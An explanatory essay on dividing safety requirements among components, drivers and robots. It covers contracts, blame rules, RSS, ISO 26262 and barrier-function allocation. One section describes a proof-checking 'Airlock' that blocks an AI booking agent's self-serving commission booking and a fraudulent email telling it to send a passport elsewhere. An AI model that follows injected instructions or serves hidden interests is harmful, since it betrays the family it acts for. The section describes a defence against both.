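The composite guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. The composite assumption is the weakest one that, together with each component's guarantee, ensures what the other component assumes. For example, if the brake manufacturer guarantees 0.2 seconds, the rest of the car no longer has to ensure what the braking software assumes about the brakes, only what the manufacturer assumes, such as enough hydraulic pressure.

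Engineers use a relation called refinement to test whether the shares add up to the requirement. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) defines one contract as refining another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. An allocation is therefore sound if the composition of the shares refines the contract for the whole system. The paper also calls a contract consistent if some component could satisfy it. A consistent contract may still be infeasible, because the driver or motor actually in the car may be unable to satisfy it.

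Composition assumes that every component meets its contract, so it alone provides no fault tolerance. For the system to tolerate a fault in any one component, the other components' contracts must still refine the requirement without that component's guarantee.

### A crash in which everyone kept their promises

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second in fog, with an obstacle ahead. Three parties have made promises, with invented figures.

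| Party | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor maker | Fog no denser than specified | The sensor detects the obstacle at 60 metres and alerts the driver |
| Driver | An alert on detection | Takes over and brakes within 3 seconds |
| Brake maker | A speed of at most 20 metres per second | The car stops within 50 metres of the driver braking |

During the takeover alone, the car travels 20 × 3 = 60 metres. It reaches the obstacle at full speed just as the driver starts to brake, although it needed another 50 metres to stop. All the assumptions held and everyone kept their promises, so an investigator who applies the blame rule finds nobody at fault. The allocation was unsound, because it should have satisfied

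detection distance ≥ speed × takeover time + braking distance

and 60 is less than 60 + 50.

The designers could require a sensor that detects obstacles at 110 metres, or slow the car down in fog. Stopping from 20 metres per second within 50 metres requires a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. At that deceleration, a car travelling at v metres per second needs 3v + v²/8 metres in all, which fits within 60 metres if v is just under 13 metres per second, or about 47 kilometres an hour.

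They could also calculate what the third party must do, given the other two, using an operation from contract theory called the quotient. It takes the system's contract and the contracts of the known components and returns the missing share. The sensor and brakes leave 60 − 50 = 10 metres, so whoever brakes must start within 0.5 seconds. That share makes the allocation sound, but a driver who has been supervising automation in fog can't feasibly meet it, whereas an automatic brake might.

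Under the blame rule, whoever divided the requirement cannot be at fault, because that party has no contract. The carmaker could accept a contract guaranteeing that the components' contracts together refine the requirement for the car. The carmaker would then be at fault for the crash in the fog.

The carmaker's contract should also cover assumptions that nobody has guaranteed. If the brake maker assumes a dry road and the fog has left it wet, the car may need 70 metres to stop. The brake maker is not at fault, and nobody guaranteed a dry road. Each assumption should therefore either match another party's guarantee or be something the car can check, so that it can slow down when the road is wet.

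### Circular assumptions, and blame for both parties or neither

Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose two cars drive side by side in separate lanes. Each guarantees to stay in its own lane, assuming that the other does too. If both swerve towards each other at the same moment, they collide, but neither car's assumption held, so neither is at fault. Composing the contracts doesn't help, because the composite assumption excludes the case in which both cars leave their lanes. The cars' surroundings would then have to prevent something only the cars can prevent.

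The usual remedy is to make each guarantee depend only on the past. Each car guarantees to stay in its lane for the next tenth of a second, provided the other has stayed in its own lane until now. If both start in their lanes, both must stay there for the first tenth of a second, so both assumptions hold for the next tenth, and so on. The first car to leave its lane is at fault. If both leave in the same tenth of a second, both are at fault, because each car's assumption was true.

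*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) develops a logic in which two parties can share the blame in this way. The logic is deontic, meaning its basic statements are obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The parties act in step, and an action succeeds only if both attempt it. In one example, two robots have to lift packages together. If robot 0 is obliged to lift and doesn't try, it is to blame, whatever robot 1 does. If robot 0 tries and robot 1 doesn't, robot 1 is to blame for failing to cooperate. A contract can also allow a second attempt, and the parties then violate it only if both attempts fail.

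Both parties are to blame if, for instance, robot 0 must lift a package and open a gate in the same step but doesn't try to lift, and robot 1 doesn't help with the gate. Kharraz and colleagues also prove that a contract can be violated with neither party to blame when its clauses conflict. For example, a contract might oblige a lane-keeping motor to keep the car in its lane and forbid it to oppose the driver. When the driver steers out of the lane, the motor cannot comply with both clauses. In the fog, by contrast, the parties could keep all their promises, but those promises were not enough to meet the safety requirement.

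Kharraz and colleagues observe that someone is always to blame for a violation if the contract contains no conflicts and no clause that is impossible from the start. Designers can look for conflicts in advance by converting the contract into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions, and searching for states from which every next step violates the contract. The logic identifies who caused a violation and can count each party's repaired violations, but it doesn't consider intention or moral responsibility. It covers two parties who both know the contract, so it would need to be extended to handle a car with a driver and three suppliers.

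### A car park that allows for failures

Graebener and colleagues apply contracts to a simulated car park in which customers leave their cars at the entrance and software parks and returns them. A supervisor program accepts cars and decides where each should go, a planner chooses the path, and a tracker drives the car along it. Commands pass down this chain, and reports pass back up when a car has finished, failed or met an obstruction. The tracker's contract, for example, assumes that the planner sends only paths the car can follow and that customers leave the controls alone. It guarantees that the tracker will keep the car within 3 metres of its path, maintain a minimum distance from people and other cars, and report failures.

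The contract for the whole car park makes no assumptions. It guarantees that there are no collisions and that every working car eventually returns to its owner. Graebener and colleagues use the quotient to work out what this leaves for the customers to do. Customers must leave the car in the right position, not touch its controls, eventually ask for it and collect it, not block the way for ever, and do nothing that leads to a collision. The contract for the whole car park can omit these assumptions only because the customers' contract contains them.

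Graebener and colleagues argue that the system is safe because the tracker stops a car whenever a person or another car is within its braking distance, as long as pedestrians stay on the walkways and walk no faster than a set speed. To show that cars are eventually returned, they count the other cars between a car and its destination. This number never rises, because cars cannot overtake and the supervisor reserves space for them. It eventually falls, because each car in the way drives on, parks, leaves with its owner or breaks down and gets towed. Both proofs are sketches, and the second sets no limit on how long a return may take. The proof for the whole system also depends on the tracker staying close enough to its path, which they confirmed only by testing a range of paths.

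The design handles three failures: a blocked path, a blocked parking space and a dead engine. When an engine dies, the tracker reports it to the supervisor, other cars take another route or wait, and the design assumes that a tow truck will arrive. The contract states that a failed car cannot move until someone tows it, so the proof does not cover a car whose accelerator sticks. It does not cover lost messages either. The car park therefore tolerates only failures that immobilise a car and that the tracker detects. Graebener and colleagues leave communication errors and pedestrians who break the rules to future work.

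### Ranked rules for cars that share a road

Nobody can make every driver on a public road agree to a contract. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) proposes that each self-driving car guarantee to follow a ranking of properties such as safety, lawfulness and comfort. Each car assumes that other road users put safety first but do not always obey the law. A group of cars is compatible if each car's guarantees are among the others' assumptions about it.

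For example, a car might rank safety first, avoiding deadlock second and lawfulness third. If debris blocks its lane, it can wait, which is safe and lawful but leaves it deadlocked. It can also cross a solid line to pass the debris, which is safe and ends the deadlock but is unlawful. Each option is scored with a 1 for each property it satisfies and a 0 for each it doesn't, in order of rank, so waiting scores 101 and passing scores 110. The car compares the digits from the left and chooses to pass, because the scores first differ at the second digit, where passing has the 1.

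Phan-Minh and colleagues prove which rankings always give a consistent comparison of this kind, and that each such ranking gives only one. Manufacturers who adopt the same ranking therefore cannot interpret it differently. Phan-Minh and colleagues do not prove that the cars avoid collisions, and they assume that each car has an "oracle" that predicts which properties every possible action would satisfy.

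Two examples from Phan-Minh and colleagues show why collisions remain possible. In the first, an oncoming car can keep its speed or accelerate, while a car behind debris can wait or pass. The outcome is stable if the oncoming car accelerates and the other waits, or if the oncoming car keeps its speed and the other passes. The oncoming car prefers the first outcome, and the car behind the debris prefers the second. If each acts on its own preference, they crash, even though both have perfect predictions and know each other's rankings. Phan-Minh and colleagues suggest that the cars communicate or follow a convention.

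In the second example, two cars approach a yellow traffic light. One wrongly predicts that the light is about to turn red and slows down, on the assumption that the other will too. The other correctly predicts that both have time to get through and keeps going, and they collide. Phan-Minh and colleagues define an action as blameworthy if it violates the agent's guarantees, causing another agent's assumptions to fail and an unwanted situation to result. Whether the first car's action was blameworthy therefore depends on what the car guaranteed. Slowing down met a guarantee to take the best action according to the car's own predictions, but violated a guarantee to take the action that was actually best. Manufacturers have an obvious reason to prefer the first guarantee, and other road users to prefer the second.

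### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces predictions with explicit limits on how road users behave. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They want a car to guarantee that it never causes a collision. They point out that no car can guarantee to avoid every collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

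The best-known part of the model is the minimum distance to the car in front. It covers the worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, with a deceleration of at most B. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes with a deceleration of at least b. If the rear car's initial speed is v_r, it covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ² while responding and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Braking from that speed takes (v_r + aρ)²/2b. The front car, starting at v_f, covers v_f²/2B before it stops. To avoid a collision, the initial gap must make up the difference:

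d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the rear car takes 1 second to respond. During that second it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at no less than 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at no more than 8. In the worst case, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres while responding, reaches 22 metres per second, and needs another 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

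A car that is closer than this must make the proper response, which here means braking at b or more once the response time is over. RSS has corresponding rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with limited visibility. Its claim is that there are no collisions if all road users follow the rules. The argument is by induction: the cars start at safe distances, and whenever a distance is about to become unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again. If a collision happens, whoever failed to make the proper response is responsible. For example, if a car cuts in too closely, its driver is responsible and the car behind is not, as long as it then responds properly.

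RSS is therefore a contract that applies to everyone, with the braking limits as its assumptions. One objection is that these assumptions can fail. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost on the spot, the formula no longer subtracts 25 metres, and the rear car needs a gap of 81.5 metres. If it started 56.5 metres back and braked at only 4 metres per second squared, it would hit the wreck at about 14 metres per second, but would not be responsible under RSS. However, 4 is only the minimum deceleration. If the rear car can brake at 8, it stops after 51.25 metres, and RSS also requires a car to avoid a collision when it can do so without causing another.

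In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examine how slopes, bends and slippery patches affect the formula by changing how well cars can brake. If ice reduced the rear car's deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the example would require a distance of about 77 metres. They also correct the formula for cases in which the cars would collide before either has stopped. Suppose, ignoring response time, that a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared follows a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared. The car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the lorry 50, so the formula gives a minimum distance of 6.25 metres. But the car is faster than the lorry for the first 2.5 seconds of braking and would gain 12.5 metres on it in that time, so a car that starts 6.25 metres behind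 hits the lorry.

Allowing for every worst case would make the distance so long that the car could hardly drive in traffic. Even 56.5 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds, whereas the two-second rule gives 40 metres, and other drivers may keep moving into the longer gap. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the driving environment into many small sets of conditions, each with its own limits. The proof then holds only if the car correctly identifies which set it is in. Supporters of RSS can answer that its caution depends on the numbers chosen, not on the method. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² or more, instead of 4, the distance falls to about 36 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose the numbers. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the assumptions about other road users that such models must take into account, but does not set their values.

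Applying RSS also requires knowing where the other cars are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception errors separately and propose reducing them by combining sensing systems whose errors are approximately independent. Knight and Leveson's experiment on independently written programs is a reason to test that independence before relying on it.

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, also make each car responsible only for a space that the traffic rules assign to it, and extend the proof to whole journeys. They argue that a car faces only three types of situation: following a road, merging into traffic that has priority, and crossing a junction. For each, they design a control policy that slows the car to deal with a possible conflict and then accelerates out of it. They prove that a car that drives safely in each type of situation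 drives safely throughout the journey, provided the transitions between situations meet some timing conditions.

This lets engineers verify one car with a few neighbours instead of all possible traffic. But the proof assumes that a separate perception system provides a correct map of the surroundings and that other vehicles obey the traffic rules. Bozga and Sifakis also model traffic as vehicles, signals and a map. The theorem would therefore not have covered the Uber crash in Tempe, in which perception failed and the victim was a pedestrian.

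### Requiring a proof before each action

Parties can also use a contract to prevent violations instead of assigning blame for them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that act on someone's behalf by calling tools, such as functions that book hotels or send documents. Each call must come with a formal proof that it complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the Airlock can check it easily.

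The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. If C is the contract's constraint and the agent sees only part of the current state, the statement is:

for every state that fits what the agent sees and satisfies C, every state that the tool could produce during the call also satisfies C

The agent must also show that the tool's model covers the call, since otherwise the statement could be true only because it applies to no cases.

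In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no qualifying rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking meets the rules and the Airlock blocks it. When a fraudulent email later tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the Airlock blocks that too, without needing to detect the conflict of interest or the fraud. After a first booking of 900 euros, the agent could prove that a further 1,100 euros is within the budget, but not 1,101. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the agency's fee of 300 euros without asking the family.

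The guarantees depend on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs |
| Coverage | The models of the tools include everything that can happen during a call |
| Initialization and control | The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock keeps it in one between calls |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs as specified |
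| Fidelity | The records continue to describe the world correctly |
| Adequacy | Keeping to the constraints is enough for the safety the parties want |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the system only through the Airlock |

Ciliberto and colleagues prove from the first four that the constraints hold at every instant until the contract ends. Fidelity and adequacy extend the result from the records to the world. Isolation extends it to every agent, including malicious ones, so no one has to examine the agents.

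The agent therefore has no share of the safety requirement, and the allocation works whatever the agent does. Responsibility for it has passed to the people who write the contract, model the tools and run the Airlock. If a hotel adds a charge that the records omit, fidelity fails and the family may exceed its budget even though every proof was valid. An expert, possibly a language model, rates the hotels, and the parties agree to treat the ratings as true. The agent is also not guaranteed to finish the job. If it doesn't, the family gets the fee back at the deadline.

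The proofs cover one agent under one contract. The method would also be hard to apply to steering a car, because the agent takes seconds to prepare a request and the Airlock has to keep the system safe by itself in the meantime. For a travel booking, the Airlock can usually wait, or end the contract and refund the money. A car would need a safe fallback at every moment, such as enough distance to stop behind the car in front.

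### Supplier agreements under ISO 26262

Car companies follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and rarely write contracts in formal logic. The carmaker normally analyses what could go wrong, sets safety goals, breaks them into requirements and assigns those to components. Each goal has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the parts concerned.

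When a carmaker and a supplier develop something together, the standard requires a development interface agreement. It names each side's safety manager and lists which company performs each activity, the documents they exchange and the target values the component must meet. Companies often write it as a table, with a row for each task and letters showing who carries it out, approves it, supports it or needs to know about it. This deals with some of the problems of separate ownership, because someone has an explicit duty to analyse the effects of a failed sensor and pass on the result.

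Suppliers also develop components before they know which car will contain them. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier states its assumptions about the rest of the car, and the carmaker must check that they hold in its car. This arrangement is an assume-guarantee contract written in prose. Under the standard, engineers can also meet one ASIL D requirement with two components developed to ASIL B, but only if they show that the two are sufficiently independent, which includes looking for common-cause faults.

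An assume-guarantee contract divides behaviour, but a development interface agreement mostly divides work, so both companies can complete every task in the table and still produce an unsound allocation. Each agreement is also between only two parties. In the fog example, the carmaker would have one agreement with the sensor maker and another with the brake maker, but the two suppliers would have none with each other, and the driver would have none at all. Only the carmaker could notice that the distances were inconsistent. ISO 26262 might not require it to check, because the standard concerns hazards from malfunctions, and in the fog every part worked as specified. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when working components are not good enough for the situation.

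### What a person can guarantee

The driver's promise to take over within 3 seconds is the weakest of the three in the fog example, because no driver can be certain of keeping it. Li and colleagues let the guarantees in a contract include chance constraints, which require a condition to hold with at least a given probability. The driver's guarantee might then become "takes over within 3 seconds with probability at least 0.95".

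Contracts of this kind can still be combined. If the sensor and the brakes each fail with probability at most 0.0001 and the driver with probability at most 0.05, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum, 0.0502, whether or not the failures are independent. The chain therefore works with probability at least 0.9498. Improving the sensor or brakes can hardly raise this figure. If the requirement is 0.9999, the designers have to make the car safe without relying on the driver to take over.

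The blame rule works less well when the promise is a probability. If a driver once takes 4 seconds to take over, that doesn't show that the probability is below 0.95, because the promise allows 1 failure in 20. Only a long series of takeovers could show that, and the series would be better evidence about drivers in general than about this one. The figure also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured, like the driver's miss rate in the redundancy calculation.

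ISO 26262 already builds such probabilities into the requirements for components. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it, and how easily drivers can control it. A hazard is "simply controllable" if at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid harm, and "normally controllable" if at least 90 per cent could. For the most severe and most frequent hazards, a rating of "simply controllable" lowers the required level from ASIL D to ASIL B, and "normally controllable" lowers it to ASIL C. An optimistic assumption about drivers leads to less rigorous development of the component that drivers are supposed to back up, as Boeing's assumptions about pilots did for MCAS.

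These percentages are also difficult to establish. If all 20 test drivers control a hazard, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that at least 86 per cent of drivers would. To show 99 per cent with the same confidence, they would need 299 successes in a row from people who resemble ordinary drivers and don't expect the failure.

Guarantees about what people will not or cannot do can be firmer than guarantees about how they will react. Graebener and colleagues' car park relies on pedestrians staying below a maximum walking speed, which is almost certain if the designers set the maximum high enough. A limit on the torque that a driver can apply to the wheel is similarly reliable. However, a high limit forces the machine to allow for much more than most people ever do.

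Designers can also replace a promise about the future with a condition that the machine checks continuously. A car with a camera facing the driver could drive at 20 metres per second in clear weather while the driver watches the road, and slow down when the driver looks away. In the fog it would slow to 13 metres per second whatever the driver was doing, because even a driver who reacts within 3 seconds would have too little room at a higher speed. The designers would still rely on a probability to account for drivers who look at the road but fail to see what is on it.

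## Dividing a safety requirement while the system runs

A contract fixes each party's share before the journey begins, but what a driver or a motor can contribute changes from moment to moment. Control engineers have therefore developed methods that redivide a safety condition many times a second. They designed most of these for groups of robots, but the same algebra applies to a driver and a motor steering one car.

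### The barrier condition and the safety filter

A control barrier function, written h, gives each state of a system a number that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. For a car near the edge of its lane, h can be the distance to the edge in metres. A controller that reacted only when h reached zero would react too late, so the barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

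dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The designer chooses the positive number α. If α is 0.5 per second, a car 2 metres from the edge may approach it at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.5 metres the limit is 0.25 metres per second, and at the edge it is zero. A car that starts in its lane and always obeys the condition therefore stays in the lane. The function h is a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, some available control meets the condition.

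A safety filter enforces this condition and otherwise leaves the command alone. At each step it solves a small optimization problem:

minimize (u − u_desired)², subject to the barrier condition

Suppose the car is 0.5 metres from the edge. If the driver steers towards it at 0.2 metres per second, the filter changes nothing, but at 0.8 metres per second, the filter reduces the speed towards the edge to 0.25 metres per second.

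Real steering changes a car's sideways speed only gradually, so the command doesn't appear in dh/dt. Engineers therefore apply the rule twice. They define ψ = dh/dt + α₁h, which must stay at zero or above, and require dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ, which contains the acceleration. If α₁ and α₂ are both 0.5 and the car is 1 metre from the edge, approaching at 0.4 metres per second, ψ is 0.1 and the car must accelerate away from the edge by at least 0.15 metres per second squared. Most of the robots described below need this two-step version, but the worked examples mostly use speeds as the commands to keep the arithmetic short.

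### Splitting one condition into shares

Suppose the car is 0.5 metres from the edge and a gust pushes it towards the edge at 1.75 metres per second. The motor adds a sideways speed u₁ away from the edge, and the driver adds u₂. Since the car may approach at no more than 0.25 metres per second, the two together must supply the rest:

u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1.5

One computer could choose u₁ and u₂ together. *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2021) points out that at least one agent would then have to know how every other agent moves, and that the problem grows with the number of agents. It instead has each of n agents meet 1/n of the condition on its own. *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) had already used a "load sharing function" to divide the condition among agents. In that scheme, an agent's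 command can jump when the agent starts or stops influencing the condition, which a driver would feel as a jerk of the wheel.

To state the split in general, engineers write the condition as

b + G₁u₁ + G₂u₂ ≥ 0

Here b collects everything that the present commands don't affect, and G₁ and G₂ measure how strongly each command acts. In the gust example, b is −1.5 and both Gs are 1. Each agent receives a fraction θ of b and must satisfy its own inequality:

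θ₁b + G₁u₁ ≥ 0 and θ₂b + G₂u₂ ≥ 0, where θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 and neither θ is negative

Any such split is sound because the two inequalities add up to the original condition when the fractions sum to 1. Sah and Keshavan's proof requires nothing of the fractions except that they sum to 1, so the allocation remains sound even if a designer changes them at every step.

A split may still be infeasible. Suppose the motor can supply between −2 and 2, and the driver, who has a light grip, between −0.5 and 0.5. Equal shares of 0.75 fail because the driver can't supply that much. Shares of 1.0 for the motor and 0.5 for the driver are feasible, as is any other split that assigns the driver 0.5 or less.

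Shares of 1.0 and 0.5 don't tolerate a fault. If the driver contributes nothing, the motor can still meet its share by supplying 1.0, even though it could supply another 1.0. The total is then only 1.0, and the car approaches the edge at 0.75 metres per second, three times the permitted speed. If the gust continues and the motor keeps supplying two thirds of the requirement, the car leaves its lane in about three quarters of a second.

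If the motor's share were 1.5 and the driver's 0, the requirement would still be met with a passive driver. It would not be met if the driver pulled towards the edge with the full 0.5, because the total would again be 1.0. To cover anything the driver might do, the motor must supply 2.0, its maximum. No allocation covers the loss of the motor, because the driver can supply only a third of the requirement.

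### When no fraction works

An agent that must meet several conditions at once can face a harder problem. Suppose robot 1 stands to the left of robot 2, and the gap between them must not shrink. If u₁ is robot 1's speed to the left and u₂ is robot 2's speed to the right, this requires u₁ + u₂ ≥ 0. A forklift is approaching robot 1 from the left, so robot 1 must move right at 1 metre per second or more (−u₁ ≥ 1). Each robot can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction.

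A central planner would send both robots to the right, robot 1 at 1.5 metres per second (u₁ = −1.5) and robot 2 at 2 (u₂ = 2). This plan meets each condition with 0.5 to spare. Sah and Keshavan define the feasibility reserve as the amount to spare on the tightest condition under the best joint plan, so here it is 0.5. If the reserve is negative, no joint plan meets every condition.

If the shared condition is divided into fractions, each robot's share of b is 0 because b itself is 0. Robot 1 must then satisfy u₁ ≥ 0 whatever θ is, which means it must not move right. But its other condition requires it to move right at 1 metre per second. The best it can do is move right at 0.5 metres per second, which misses both conditions by 0.5. The worst local margin under the best split is therefore −0.5, while the joint reserve is 0.5.

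In this example, the difference comes only from splitting the requirement into fractions, although Sah and Keshavan describe it as a gap that decentralization introduces. If the shares are instead amounts that add up to the requirement, robot 1's share can be u₁ ≥ −1.5 and robot 2's can be u₂ ≥ 1.5. Robot 1 may then move right at between 1 and 1.5 metres per second, and robot 2 must move right at 1.5 or more. Such a split exists whenever a joint solution does, because each agent's share can be its contribution to that solution, minus part of any surplus.

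*Distributed Safe Navigation of Multi-Agent Systems using Control Barrier Function-Based Optimal Controllers* (2024) gives each agent one adjustable amount for each condition. Agents exchange information with their neighbours so that meeting the local conditions also meets the joint one. They need time and messages to find the right amounts, and until the amounts add up to the requirement, meeting the local conditions doesn't guarantee that the joint one is met. *A continuous-time violation-free multi-agent optimization algorithm* (2024) identifies the central difficulty as solving a joint problem with only local information while safety remains guaranteed.

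### Finding the best fractions

When a workable set of fractions exists, Sah and Keshavan find one with a linear program, an optimization problem that contains only linear expressions and that computers solve quickly. An agent's margin is the most by which it can exceed the tightest of its shares. The program maximizes the smallest margin in the group:

maximize t, subject to t ≤ θb + Gu for every agent and every condition that involves it

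The fractions for each condition must also sum to 1, and each command must stay within its agent's limits. If the best t is zero or more, every agent can meet its shares, but if t is negative, no set of fractions makes that possible.

In the gust example, the motor's margin is 2 minus its share, and the driver's is 0.5 minus theirs. The smaller margin is largest when the motor's share is 1.5 and the driver's is 0, which leaves both agents 0.5 to spare. This solution tolerates a passive driver, but only by coincidence. If the motor's limit were 1.6, the program would assign 1.3 to the motor and 0.2 to the driver. A passive driver would then leave the total too low, although the motor could have supplied the whole 1.5. Maximizing margins keeps the agents further from their limits, but it does not guarantee fault tolerance.

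A central computer solves the program, so it needs every robot's state and limits. If a workable split exists, the computer broadcasts only the fractions, and each robot chooses, from among the commands that meet its shares, the one closest to its own plan. If no workable split exists, the robots apply the program's commands, which keep the worst shortfall as small as possible.

Sah and Keshavan tested this in simulations of 6 to 12 robots crossing a square 5.2 metres wide. The robots could accelerate only forwards or backwards. Their shares of the safety requirement changed 50 times a second. In the mixed fleets, the strongest robots could accelerate up to four times as hard as the weakest. They ran each method on the same 160 tasks with each type of fleet.

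| Method | Infeasible steps, identical robots | Infeasible steps, mixed robots | Mixed-fleet runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fractions | 50.4% | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| Fractions weighted by capability | 48.2% | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Linear program | 6.0% | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |
| One central filter | 6.8% | 5.6% | n/a |

Dividing each pair's condition by capability worked little better than dividing it equally. Both rules treat each pair separately, but a robot in a crowd belongs to several pairs and may receive shares that conflict. In one situation with 8 robots and 25 pairs, equal division left three robots with no permissible command, and division by capability left two. The linear program shifted duties to robots with spare capacity so that all eight had a permissible command, though the smallest margin was only 0.001.

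The linear program did 0.8 percentage points better than the central filter on identical robots, but this difference is weak evidence about which method is better. The linear program can't beat the central filter in any one state, because a joint solution exists whenever all the shares are feasible. The difference can arise because the runs diverge and reach different states.

A violation rate of 15 per cent (24 of 160 runs) is still far too high for a real vehicle. Sah and Keshavan also leave hardware tests to future work and don't guarantee that the robots reach their goals, so a group could remain safe by standing still indefinitely.

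When no joint plan exists, the same mathematics helps to explain why. In 52 conflicts, Sah and Keshavan used it to identify the pairs of robots whose conditions ruled out a plan. Relaxing those conditions made it possible to meet the rest in 94 per cent of cases. Simpler rules, such as relaxing the condition for the closest pair, worked in 4 to 6 per cent.

They also prove that more powerful motors can't resolve some conflicts. Suppose two robots are exactly side by side, drifting towards each other, and each can accelerate only forwards or backwards. Accelerating, however hard, has no immediate effect on the gap between them.

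### Asking the neighbours

Agents can also negotiate feasible shares without a central computer. Butler and Paré (2023), in *Collaborative Safety-Critical Control for Dynamically Coupled Networked Systems*, consider networks in which the state of one part directly affects the others. They illustrate the method with an epidemic, in which each place can raise its own recovery rate but also receives infections from its neighbours.

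Each agent first calculates how much of its safety requirement it can meet alone. If it falls short, it requests the rest from its neighbours, in proportion to how strongly each one influences it. An agent that is 1.5 short and has two equally influential neighbours requests 0.75 from each. If one can supply only 0.5, it reports a shortfall of 0.25, and the agent requests 1.0 from the other neighbour. The negotiation arrives at the feasible shares of 1.0 and 0.5 that an equal split missed in the gust example.

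Butler and Paré prove that this procedure finds at least one safe action for every agent, provided that safe actions exist and that the requests each agent receives don't directly oppose each other. A steering wheel turns only left or right, so the proof doesn't apply if one neighbour needs a car to steer further left and another needs it to steer further right, even if some position of the wheel would satisfy both. The proof also lets the number of rounds grow without limit, which may not matter in an epidemic but does in a car, where there is limited time to act.

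### Giving the whole duty to one agent

Some methods assign the whole safety condition for a pair of robots to one of them. Each robot then has fewer conditions to meet, and the two don't both swerve when one swerve would be enough. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025), each robot in a pair estimates how much it would have to change its planned acceleration to avoid the collision. It bids the square of that change, and the lower bidder must meet the condition. A robot that would exceed its limits bids infinity. If both bid infinity, both try to avoid the collision until one of them can do so within its limits.

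Assigning an entire safety condition to one robot makes poor use of the robots' combined ability. If a condition requires 1.5 units and each of two robots can supply 1, neither can meet it alone, but they can meet it together by supplying 0.75 each.

To calculate the responsible robot's avoiding acceleration, Autenrieb and Spiller also assume that the other robot mirrors it if the two are in radio contact, and holds its course if they aren't. The first assumption fits badly with the auction, which has just released the other robot from the duty to avoid. If a pair needs 4 units of acceleration apart, the responsible robot would supply 2 and rely on the other for 2. If the other robot continues with its plan instead, the pair may get only half of what it needs. The robots stayed safe in simulations with 3, 8 and 20 robots, but these can't rule out such a shortfall.

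*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation*, by Autenrieb, Spiller and two colleagues, replaces the local auctions with one calculation for the whole group. The calculation assigns each pair's safety condition to at least one of the two robots and minimizes the total estimated effort.

The method's proof of safety assumes a correct bound on what the neighbour does and that each robot can meet all its assigned duties together. Sah and Keshavan's program checks the second assumption, which is a strong one because the method estimates the effort for each duty separately. Accelerating left by 1 unit to avoid one neighbour takes little effort, and so does accelerating right by 1 to avoid another, but a robot can't do both at once.

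In a simulation of 100 robots, the assignment reduced the time until all had reached their goals from 22.6 to 7.5 seconds, because the robots stopped reacting unnecessarily to one another. The researchers ignored the limits on the robots' acceleration for this comparison, so it does not show whether real robots could carry out the duties.

### Paying to keep one's course

Robots with different owners may disagree about who should give way, and the owners may not want to reveal how urgent their journeys are. In *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026) let the robots bid for "avoidance credits", which add up to 1. The more credit a robot wins, the less it has to change course. When two robots meet, one with 70 per cent of the credit makes 30 per cent of the correction.

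Each robot bids a price and a quantity, and pays the value that the others lose because it takes part. Under this rule, which generalizes the second-price auction, no robot can gain by misstating how much it values the credit. If all robots bid honestly, the auction divides the credit to maximize its total value, and no robot has to disclose its full preferences.

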